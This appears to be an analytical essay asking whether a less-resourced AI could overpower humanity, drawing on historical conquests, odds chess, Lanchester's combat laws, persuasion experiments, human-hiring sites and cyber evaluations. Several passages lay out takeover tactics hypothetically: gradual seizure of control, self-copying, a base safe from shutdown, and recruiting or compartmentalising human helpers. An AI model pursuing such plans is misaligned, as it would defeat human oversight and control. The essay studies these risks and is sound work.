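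### Expelling and dominating

Vietnamese soldiers never occupied Washington and the Zulus never threatened London, which might suggest that a worse-armed side can expel a stronger power but never dominate it.

Mack argues that the guerrillas in the wars he studied won because they couldn't attack the foreign power at home, so it could leave without risking its survival. If they had been able to threaten that survival, it would have fought much harder. Their weakness therefore helped them expel France and the United States, but it also kept them from dominating either country.

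Worse-armed forces have also defeated opponents who had nowhere else to go. North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975, two years after American troops left, and has ruled the South ever since. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and still govern Afghanistan. Both defeated armies had some American equipment, especially aircraft, that was more advanced than their opponents', but they could no longer count on American support. The Chinese Communists started with far fewer weapons than the government and took mainland China in 1949, and Fidel Castro's guerrillas took over Cuba in 1959.

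None of these winners stayed a poorly armed guerrilla force to the end. The Chinese Communists built large regular armies, partly with captured weapons. North Vietnam's army entered Saigon with Soviet and Chinese tanks. In all four wars, many of the losing government's soldiers surrendered or deserted, and the winners often got their equipment.

An AI trying to outlast humanity would be in a different position from the Vietnamese, because people couldn't withdraw from a war over their own future. If Mack is right, they would probably fight with everything they had, but they would first have to recognise what was at stake. If an AI gained control gradually, and each step seemed easier to accept than to reverse, people might treat every step as a limited problem until they had too little left to fight with.

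### How the Mongols and Manchus conquered China

Horsemen from the north twice conquered China, a far larger and richer society than their own, and stayed to rule it. These conquests are the hardest cases for the view that a worse-armed people can't dominate a stronger one.

The Mongols had superb cavalry, but rivers, warships and walled cities protected southern China's Song dynasty. Its key defences on the Han River were the twin cities of Xiangyang and Fancheng. Liu Zheng, a Song commander who had defected, urged the Mongol ruler Kublai Khan to attack there and helped him build a river fleet. The campaign began in 1267, and the Mongols surrounded the cities but couldn't break in for years.

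Kublai then asked his nephew, who ruled Persia, for siege engineers. Two men known as Ismail and Ala al-Din came and built counterweight trebuchets, which used a falling weight to throw a heavy stone and hit much harder than the catapults that Chinese armies worked by pulling on ropes. Fancheng fell early in 1273. Xiangyang's commander, Lü Wenhuan, surrendered soon afterwards, joined the Mongols, and helped persuade other Song officers to do the same. The Song capital surrendered in 1276, the last resistance ended in 1279, and Kublai's dynasty ruled China until 1368.

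The Manchus had a similar problem with cannons. In 1626 their leader, Nurhaci, attacked the city of Ningyuan, and Ming dynasty soldiers drove him back with European-style guns mounted on the walls. His successor, Hong Taiji, had Chinese craftsmen work on casting the same kind of gun, and they had succeeded by 1631. Two years later the Ming officers Kong Youde and Geng Zhongming, who had led a mutiny, defected to him with cannons and trained gunners, some of whom had learned from Portuguese instructors.

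Even with artillery, the Manchus needed an opportunity to take Beijing, and a Chinese rebellion gave them one. In 1644 a rebel army captured the city, and the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself. The Ming general Wu Sangui, who was guarding the main pass through the Great Wall, joined forces with the Manchus against the rebels, and the Manchus took Beijing and kept it. Chinese soldiers did much of the fighting over the following decades, and Chinese officials much of the administration. Their dynasty lasted until 1912.

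So a people can start with worse technology and end up dominating its opponent for centuries, though neither of these peoples was still badly equipped when it won. Both got the missing tools from others who already knew how to make and use them, much as Cortés got most of his army from the Aztecs' neighbours. A Mongol general could use trebuchets without inventing them or even understanding them very well, as long as he had labourers, timber, stone and an engineer who would work for him.

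The conquerors also had a lot to offer. By the time of Xiangyang, the Mongols already ruled northern China and Persia, with their workshops, farms and taxes, so they could send for an expert thousands of kilometres away and expect him to come. The Manchus gave defecting officers titles and high commands when the Ming state was failing to pay its own troops. An AI recruiting people with skills it lacked would likewise need money, credible promises or credible threats.

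### Contests between equal minds

There is no good evidence that either side in any of these wars was more intelligent than the other. The Mongols are not known to have been better than the Song at learning or inventing, and the Ethiopians who lost in 1936 were no less intelligent than those who had won at Adwa forty years before. The victories came from strategy, learning, numbers, resolve and help from others.

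These wars lend some support to people who expect an AI takeover. If people have found ways around a technology gap this often, a much better mind might find more of them, and faster. Lautaro needed years among the Spaniards to learn how to beat their cavalry, and a faster learner might have needed weeks. This is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from these wars how large the effect would be.

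A better mind would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. It might have designed something as good as the earthworks at Gate Pā, but someone still had to dig them before the British arrived. It might have persuaded the engineers to come to Xiangyang, or designed the trebuchets itself. Beyond advising the Zulus not to fight at Ulundi, it probably could have done little for them there, because they were charging Gatling guns across open ground.

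## How much can skill make up for fewer or worse weapons?

Once the Zulus at Ulundi had begun to charge, no plan could have saved them. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, thinks a superintelligence at war with humanity would be in the same position. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines a chess game against an opponent a hundred times smarter than any human. If both sides have all their pieces, a top human player can at best hope for a draw. If the superintelligence has only its king and pawns, Hoel expects that even he, an unpractised player, would win.

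He argues that intelligence often matters less as games get more complicated, because small events have unpredictable effects, and numbers and resources start to decide the result. His example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and raise armies. He guesses that a great human player with a 30-second head start would consistently beat a superintelligence. Conquering the world would be much harder, like starting with a single drone, the game's basic worker, when the opponent's bases already cover the whole map.

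Hoel is surely right that a superintelligence with only a king and pawns would lose to an opponent with a full set of pieces. On the usual scale, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so the superintelligence would have 8 points against 39. It is much harder to guess who would win at 36 against 39, or 30 against 39, and chess players have been testing such handicaps.

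### Chess with missing pieces

A strong player "gives odds" by starting without a piece. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free chess program that learned by playing billions of games against itself. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese report on one of its matches, puts its rating above 3,600, compared with 2,833 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

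1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a lead of 200 points is worth 76 per cent, and a lead of 600 about 97 per cent.

At first Leela was not especially good at giving odds. In March 2024 it lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games that it started without a knight. An ordinary engine chooses moves assuming its opponent will find the best reply. That works badly when it is a knight down, because every move loses against best play and the engine has little basis for choosing a confusing position over a simple one. Leela's developers then trained special versions against programs that imitate human players, which taught those versions where people go wrong.

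*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that even then, examining more positions improved Leela's odds versions only up to a point. Beyond it, they began to play like ordinary engines again and lost more often. A new search method removed this problem and gained the bots about 150 rating points against people online. Much of Leela's success therefore depends on knowledge of its opponents' weaknesses as well as of chess.

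Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 13 of 16 games to the chess engine Leela when it played without a knight, Larry Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the Leela bots on his home computers. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he adds that Nakamura also lost a match when Leela played without a rook, and drew an even faster one when it played without a queen. The other results below come from VnExpress, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each human had the listed time for the whole game, plus a few seconds for every move.

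| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14–2 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2,714 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | Strong club players and masters, average 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |
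| A queen (the human has no queenside knight) | Jeffery Xiong, over 2,700 at blitz | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |

The chess engine Leela scored three-quarters of the points against some of the best players alive while playing without one of its rooks. Between humans, a rook is a huge advantage, and strong players often resign when they are a rook behind.

### Where the compensation runs out

Having more time helped the human players a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes an earlier match in which Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster Awonder Liang. Liang drew four and lost six of the ten three-minute games, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated well below Nakamura, won his match because he had an hour for each game. He won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked together, which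 engines have long handled badly, and later played safe to protect his lead.

Leela moved almost immediately in that match, and in Jerusalem it played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed, so these results may understate what it could do with more time. But the Leela Chess Zero team calculated that, without a rook, it performed about 600 rating points worse against people who had 90 minutes than against people who had three minutes. They estimate that at long time limits a player rated about 2,400 should break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 should break even against Leela without a knight.

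These estimates support Hoel more than the blitz scores do. A player rated 2,600 is about 1,000 points below Leela, and with equal pieces would expect to score about three points in a thousand games. (This is only a rough guide, because engine and human ratings come from different pools.) But an extra knight, one piece out of sixteen, is enough to make the match even if the player has an afternoon to think.

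The human still has to play very well. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, beat Leela from a rook up, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela can't force a win from a lost position, so it complicates the game until the human misses something. Against a perfect opponent it would lose every game, however much better it became, because a missing rook is enough to lose and skill can only exploit mistakes.

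Hoel's claim that complexity makes intelligence matter less seems wrong for chess. An engine playing with fewer pieces benefits from complicated positions because it can calculate further ahead in them than its human opponent, who wants to exchange pieces so that there is less to overlook. Hoel's claim is more plausible when neither side can predict how a complex situation will develop, as with the weather.

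Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could achieve a winning score over 30 games against the chess engine Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. After 300 games, Leela had scored over 86 per cent against masters, so he gave them an extra second a move. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Xiong won the prize, and human wins took more than 70 moves on average. But participants found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually repeated moves when it was far behind. A player who only needed to avoid losing would have had a much easier task than one trying for the prize.

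Almost anyone can beat a strong chess engine if it starts with enough pieces missing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, covers games in which the engine Leela gives up as much as a queen and two rooks. In a comment on the post, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes playing against Leela when it had no bishops or knights, which put it 12 points behind. The reader lost several games and then won by keeping pieces defended and exchanging them whenever possible. Near the end, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could examine each one.

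According to the post, online games may exaggerate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many play too fast because Leela plays fast. This objection applies less to the prize matches and the Jerusalem tournament.

### Lanchester's two laws

In chess, equal trades help the side with more pieces because they make the ratio more lopsided. Eight pieces against nine is nearly even, but after seven equal trades it is one against two. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how large this effect is in battle. His equations show how much better each fighter must be to make up for being outnumbered, which depends on how the two sides fight.

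Let *A* be the number of fighters on the smaller side at any time and *B* the number on the larger side, with starting values *A*₀ and *B*₀. Each fighter on the smaller side puts enemies out of action at a rate *a*, and each fighter on the larger side does so at a rate *b*. Both rates depend on skill and weapons.

Suppose first that they fight with swords in a mountain pass, where only *n* pairs can fight at a time and the rest have to wait. Each side's losses depend on the number of duels and the other side's ability:

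d*A*/d*t* = −*bn*
d*B*/d*t* = −*an*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both time and *n*, leaving d*A*/d*B* = *b*/*a*. Integrating from the start of the battle gives

*a*(*A*₀ − *A*) = *b*(*B*₀ − *B*)

The sides are evenly matched when *aA*₀ = *bB*₀, because both would then reach zero together. Under this *linear law*, 100 fighters facing 1,000 must each be 10 times as effective as an opponent to be evenly matched. The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a small force is then harder to hit.

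Now give everyone a rifle and put them in an open field. Everybody can shoot at once and choose any target, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*
d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing again gives *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*, and integrating gives

*a*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *b*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

The sides are evenly matched when *aA*₀² = *bB*₀². Under this *square law*, each of the 100 must be 100 times as effective as each of the 1,000. This is because the larger side fires ten times as many shots at a tenth as many targets, so each fighter on the smaller side comes under 100 times as much fire as each fighter on the larger side.

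The table shows how 100 fighters would do against 1,000 if both sides fought to the end.

| Effectiveness of each of the 100 | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The 1,000 win and lose 100 | The 1,000 win and lose 5 |
| 10 times | Both sides are wiped out | The 1,000 win and lose 51 |
| 50 times | The 100 win and lose 20 | The 1,000 win and lose 293 |
| 100 times | The 100 win and lose 10 | Both sides are wiped out |
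| 200 times | The 100 win and lose 5 | The 100 win and lose 29 |

Fighters who are 50 times as good as their enemies win easily in the pass but all die in the field. A clever commander of the smaller side would therefore fight in the pass, or fight the enemy one group at a time. If the 1,000 arrive in the open field as ten separate groups of 100, each group reduces *A*² by (*b*/*a*) × 100², and all ten reduce it by (*b*/*a*) × 100,000. The smaller side starts with an *A*² of 10,000, so it breaks even if its fighters are 10 times as effective as the enemy's. Against all 1,000 at once, they would have to be 100 times as effective, so a commander who splits the enemy this way gains as much as from a tenfold improvement in every weapon.

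The equations rest on strong assumptions. All the fighters on a side are identical, and they stay equally effective however tired or frightened they get. Nobody retreats, surrenders or receives reinforcements. Under the square law, everyone can see and reach every enemy and immediately finds a new target after each kill. Chance averages out, which is reasonable for thousands of soldiers but not for five. Real armies usually stop fighting long before the last soldier dies, and a side that is good at frightening its opponent may win with far less killing than the equations predict.

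An AI that could copy itself would have some control over its numbers (*A*) as well as the effectiveness of each copy (*a*). Under the square law, doubling the number of copies would help as much as making each copy four times as effective, provided the AI had the machines to run the extra copies.

### How much better can one fighter be?

Training can greatly improve how well people fight. RAND, an American research institute, describes a study by Hammon and Horowitz of mock air combat against skilled pilots who used Soviet tactics. The study's model predicts that a pilot with 500 hours of flying will shoot down an opponent 35 per cent of the time and get shot down 14 per cent of the time. With 4,000 hours, those figures become 49 and 3 per cent. The more experienced pilot therefore gets about 16 kills for each loss, 6.5 times the less experienced pilot's 2.5, in much the same aircraft.

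If we treat that as the ratio of *a* to *b*, it makes up for being outnumbered 6.5 to 1 under the linear law, but only about 2.5 to 1 under the square law. Some of the improvement may come from selection, since the best pilots are likely to stay in the service longest. RAND raises this problem with the same researchers' work on landing aircraft on ships.

Flying hours build knowledge, but the takeover argument is about intelligence. The closest military evidence comes from the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which American recruits take before they enlist. It tests reading and mathematics, so it also measures schooling, but researchers often use it as a measure of mental ability. *Are Smart Tankers Better?* (Scribner et al., 1986) found that American tank crews with higher-scoring gunners shot better in live-fire exercises.

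That is some evidence that more intelligent soldiers can get more out of the same weapon, but it doesn't come close to establishing how much intelligence is worth in battle. It doesn't show that a clever crew in a poor tank would beat an average crew in a good one, because the crews weren't fighting each other. The soldiers' range of ability was also narrow, since the army rejects the lowest scorers and few soldiers are geniuses. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek, in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality*, write that fifty years of research have revealed little about which personal attributes make soldiers perform better.

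### Refighting a tank battle

Lanchester's equations combine skill and weapons into one number. Seeing how the two interact requires repeating the same battle and changing one of them at a time. The political scientist Stephen Biddle did this with a computer simulation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996).

The real battle took place in the Iraqi desert on 26 February 1991. American cavalry with M1 tanks and lighter Bradley vehicles came through a sandstorm and ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis had more vehicles and were defending. The Americans destroyed 113 Iraqi vehicles and lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire.

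The Americans had much better equipment. Their thermal sights could pick out a warm vehicle through blowing sand more than 1,600 metres beyond the distance Iraqi crews could see. American aircraft controlled the sky, and after weeks of bombing many Iraqi crews had learned to stay in shelters rather than in their tanks. But the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, and Biddle concentrated on two. Instead of digging their tanks into the ground, they parked them behind heaps of loose sand, which didn't stop shells and stood out on the flat desert. Their forward observers also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming.

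A team at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, rebuilt the battle in an army simulation called Janus and then varied the conditions. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American equipment and skill | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Both | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | About 2 |
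| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Both | 40 |
| Full equipment, but a straggling advance | Both | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, they lost about 30 vehicles, compared with 86 in the simulation of the real battle, and destroyed over 70 per cent of the American force. Their tanks were no better than before. A tank that is properly dug in stays out of sight until its commander spots a target, so the thermal sights could not detect the tanks at long range and the two sides fought at close range. The crews also had a warning, which gave them time to get back into their tanks.

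Correcting only one mistake hardly helped. If the Iraqis dug in but had no warning, the Americans caught their tanks without their crews. If they had warning but stayed behind the sand heaps, the Americans could still destroy them from farther away than the Iraqis could see. Skill made up for worse equipment only when the Iraqis made almost no mistakes. Biddle argues that advanced technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, because it gives a large advantage against an opponent that makes mistakes and a much smaller one against an opponent that doesn't.

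The results also suggest that a single number is too simple a measure of a force's effectiveness. If the effects of skill and equipment simply multiplied, removing the thermal sights should increase American losses by about the same factor whatever the Iraqis did. Instead, losses rose eightfold when the Iraqis made both mistakes and nearly twentyfold when they had a warning. The losses with thermal sights were so small that these ratios are unreliable, but the gap between them is large.

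### How far to trust the simulation

The simulated Iraqis were far better soldiers than the real ones. In Janus, both sides perform to American standards unless the user specifies otherwise, and Biddle specified only two Iraqi mistakes. The real Iraqis also shot badly, neglected their vehicles and couldn't coordinate their artillery. The estimate of almost 50 American losses therefore applies to an army of American quality with Iraqi equipment, defending ground it has prepared. Shovels and radios alone would not have enabled the real Republican Guard to inflict that many.

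The US Army ran its own version of the simulation and found much lower American losses than the original had when the Iraqis corrected these mistakes. Biddle explains that the Iraqi tanks in the army's version were only partly dug in, with their turrets always exposed. He may well be right, but then the most striking result depends on how deeply the programmers dug in each tank. The simulation of the battle as it was fought comes close to the real result, with two American losses instead of one, but there was no real battle to check the runs with skilled Iraqis against.

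In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle describes and answers the arguments of four critics who disagreed with him about why the Americans lost so few people in the war as a whole. Daryl Press thought either skill or technology alone would have been enough to keep losses low. He pointed to the Burqan oil field, where skilled US Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. As evidence for technology, he cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin that the M1 tanks won at short range, and he took the short range as a sign that the Iraqis there had fought skilfully. Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave it to the Americans' better knowledge of what was happening around them.

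Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and 11 hits from very close range, which hardly suggests skill, and they still destroyed four M1s. He also objects that Press set out to explain a one-sided victory, whereas his own theory was meant to explain a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967, which was itself a very one-sided victory. These are good replies, but they mean that Biddle's theory is about how few losses the better-armed side suffers when it wins. Press could still be right that the Americans would have won either way.

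Training exercises provide some evidence that doesn't depend on Janus. At the US Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, visiting American units with M1 tanks have fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that plays an enemy with T-72s, the Soviet-designed tank the Republican Guard used. The resident force almost always wins, according to Biddle. Its advantage is experience, since it fights these battles full-time on ground it knows. Still, its record shows that skill can overcome a real disadvantage in equipment, at least when the gap is only between two models of tank.

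Biddle's results support the takeover argument in one way. An AI with inferior weapons would have to avoid nearly all mistakes, and one would expect a mind much better than ours to be capable of that. But the Iraqis failed at basic tasks that every American officer knew how to do, such as digging in a tank and posting a lookout. The hard part was getting thousands of tired people to do these things properly every time, and a brilliant commander with the same troops might have had the same trouble. An AI that fought through machines might have less trouble.

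### What the board leaves out

Chess and Lanchester's equations both treat a lost piece or soldier as gone. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. People often change sides in real conflicts too, as former subjects of the Aztecs did when they joined Cortés. A force of 100 that faces 1,000 has to kill 900 of them, without losing anyone, to make the numbers equal. If it can persuade them to change sides, it needs only 450, because each one adds to its own strength as well as reducing the enemy's.

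This weakens Hoel's comparison with the single drone. The drone can't take over an enemy base, but an AI might break into its opponents' computers or pay some of those opponents to help. It could also steal a design or program by copying it, and the owner, who would still have the original, might not notice. So the resources an AI has at the start of a conflict might be a poor guide to what it could soon use.

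In chess, too, the fight begins when both players sit down. A human who is a rook ahead knows about the advantage, knows that Leela is playing to win, and can start exchanging pieces at once. An AI might be able to improve its position for months before anyone realised they had an opponent. Its opponents also couldn't count on the equivalent of a draw by repetition, because the AI could go on collecting resources until someone stopped it.

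In other ways chess favors the stronger mind more than a real conflict would. Leela sees the whole board, and its pieces always go where it sends them. A general often doesn't know where the enemy is, and his orders may arrive late or not at all. Programs have beaten top professionals at poker, so hidden information doesn't always help the weaker player. But a poker program starts with all the rules and a list of every card in the deck, while someone planning a takeover wouldn't even have a complete list of what could go wrong.

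Leela also had far more practice than an AI attempting a takeover would get. By December 2025, the odds bots had played over a million games against people, and their developers could change them after each defeat. An AI couldn't rehearse a takeover this way, because a single failure might warn everyone.

A long plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step will probably work. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must work, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The whole plan has a 36 per cent chance of success. If a more intelligent planner raises the chance for each step to 99 per cent, the plan's chance rises to 82 per cent. With 100 steps, though, even 99 per cent per step gives the plan only a 37 per cent chance.

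Hoel makes a similar point when he asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One of his readers answers that it needn't predict the weather if its plan will work in any weather. A good planner would look for plans like that, and would change course when a step failed instead of starting again, so the figures above are too pessimistic for it. But such plans usually need reserves, such as a second route, a spare machine or another person willing to help. An AI that began with little would have to acquire those reserves, and each attempt would give someone another chance to notice.

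## What tools and helpers can AI systems already reach?

An AI might begin with far more than Hoel's single drone. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity without bodies. He imagined an AI that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer can do. Its advantage would come from numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same machines to run a huge number of copies.

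His estimate assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 calculations and running each copy takes 10^14 a second. The calculations used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The machines could instead run 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are guesses about the 2030s and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

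The copies would earn money by trading or developing technology, rent more computers, and recruit people with pay, promises, lies or threats. People could still switch off the data centres, so Karnofsky thought the copies would need a base safe from shutdown, such as a building full of servers officially owned by a human ally. Until they had one, most of them would do their jobs and wait.

This argument depends on access and cooperation, since the copies start out on other people's machines and have to act together. It doesn't require a capacity gap. Karnofsky assumed the copies would cooperate because he wanted to show what could happen if they did.

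### Knowing what to do and doing it

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of their book, objects that these are separate abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but can't clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and "actuators" (parts such as motors that act on the world).

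The reviewer's complaint about the definition is fair, and Carlsmith avoided the same problem by leaving success at achieving objectives out of his. But companies now train models to act by rewarding them for completing tasks, so the reviewer is out of date in saying that language models only predict and that companies add the ability to plan and act with ordinary software that people can inspect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces some alarming behaviour by the company's agents partly to such training. Within computers, an agent that can run commands, read the results and save notes already has the means to act, feedback and memory.

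In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, which is about economic growth rather than a takeover, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that intelligence is what people lack. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that everyone knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for one, water workers fear for their jobs, and businesses don't want anyone digging up the street. In many places, armed gangs also make money by reselling water. He thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

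He may be too pessimistic even about water, because cities do sometimes build such systems after enough bargaining and compensation. A new water system needs almost everyone it affects to cooperate or at least tolerate it, whereas someone planning a takeover needs a few useful people to help and everyone else to fail to stop them. The planner also has to keep the plan secret, however.

### Plots that depend on other people

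Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) compares an AI without a body to Vladimir Putin planning the invasion of Ukraine. Putin worked largely in secret with a small circle, and relied on others to tell him who would collaborate and who would fight. Informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what those superiors wanted to hear. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called such difficulties "friction", and Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans suffer from it.

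Elkus expects people to cheat a machine that tries to use them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. A plotting AI would face swindlers, false data and helpers with plans of their own. He admits that this doesn't decisively refute the takeover scenarios. Cortés won even though he also depended on allies with their own aims.

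An AI could reduce some of this friction by asking many people the same question separately and comparing their answers. But every extra helper might report the AI. If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is 18 per cent with 10 helpers and 64 per cent with 50. The risk would be much lower if each helper did one harmless-looking job and never learned of the plot.

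### Talking people into things

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, chatted about it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

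The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best four in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they chose which issues everyone would argue about.

| Human persuaders | How far they shifted opinion, out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
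| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Any benefit was too small for the researchers to rule out chance.

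The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The total number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. The study therefore shows little sign of superhuman insight into people, although matching some of the world's best debaters is impressive. The result fits Karnofsky's picture of AI systems that win by doing more.

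In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A few months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

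An AI that can't act physically could persuade people to act for it, and it might raise a little money too. But a useful accomplice has to do something illegal or against their own interests, keep doing it, and stay quiet about it. Persuading participants to give away part of a free pound is a very weak test of whether an AI could recruit someone like that. The participants had also volunteered to talk to a stranger, and nobody argued the other side or warned them. An AI could talk to the same person every day, which might make the effect last, but the experiments didn't test this.

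### Hiring them instead

An AI with money can hire people instead of persuading them to help. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people through the site to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the site's own count.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. About a third (99) had been posted through channels meant for software rather than through the ordinary web page. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the typical task attracted 29 applications. People can use the software channels too, so we can't tell how many of the 99 came from an AI acting on its own. The workers couldn't tell either, because the site described the requester as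 human in all 99 cases.

Some of the tasks involved fraud or impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that picked out 52 suspicious tasks with one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time, so an AI looking for helpers there would have met very little opposition.

It might not have got much done, though. Only 37 tasks were marked "completed", and 35 of these had no worker recorded in any of the available slots. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

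YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at 779 tasks from 31 May, nearly all of them on the site RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5 per cent required someone to act in the physical world, which an AI without a body can't do. But only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and those came from 20 displayed names. Requesters had cancelled more than half of the 779. Two rival sites were nearly empty, and when YeckehZaare checked again in August, one had no open tasks and the other had four.

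YeckehZaare studied what these tasks demand of workers, but the demands also illustrate the friction that Elkus describes. About 37 per cent of the tasks asked for a photograph and 31 per cent for proof of identity. A requester who can't visit has to rely on evidence like this, which workers can fake.

Services like RentAHuman could let an AI hire people for short errands. They don't give it money, since the agent usually works for a company or developer that presumably pays. They also provide no evidence about whether people would knowingly work for an AI against other people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, warns against generalising from the early measurements until other researchers have repeated them on other sites and at other times. It also says that screening would have to catch harmful combinations of tasks that look harmless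 individually. That would be difficult if an AI spread its tasks over several sites.

### Taking over computers

An AI that can break into computers doesn't need a person to lend it one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

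In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish the simulation. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average across all attempts. The model also solved 73 per cent of separate expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

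A small gain at each step could account for the newer version's improvement from 3 to 6 in 10, as in the imaginary 20-step plan. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the chance of success at each would have to rise only from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent.

AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models, including this one, then did much better than that trend. By May they were solving nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to measure how good the models were.

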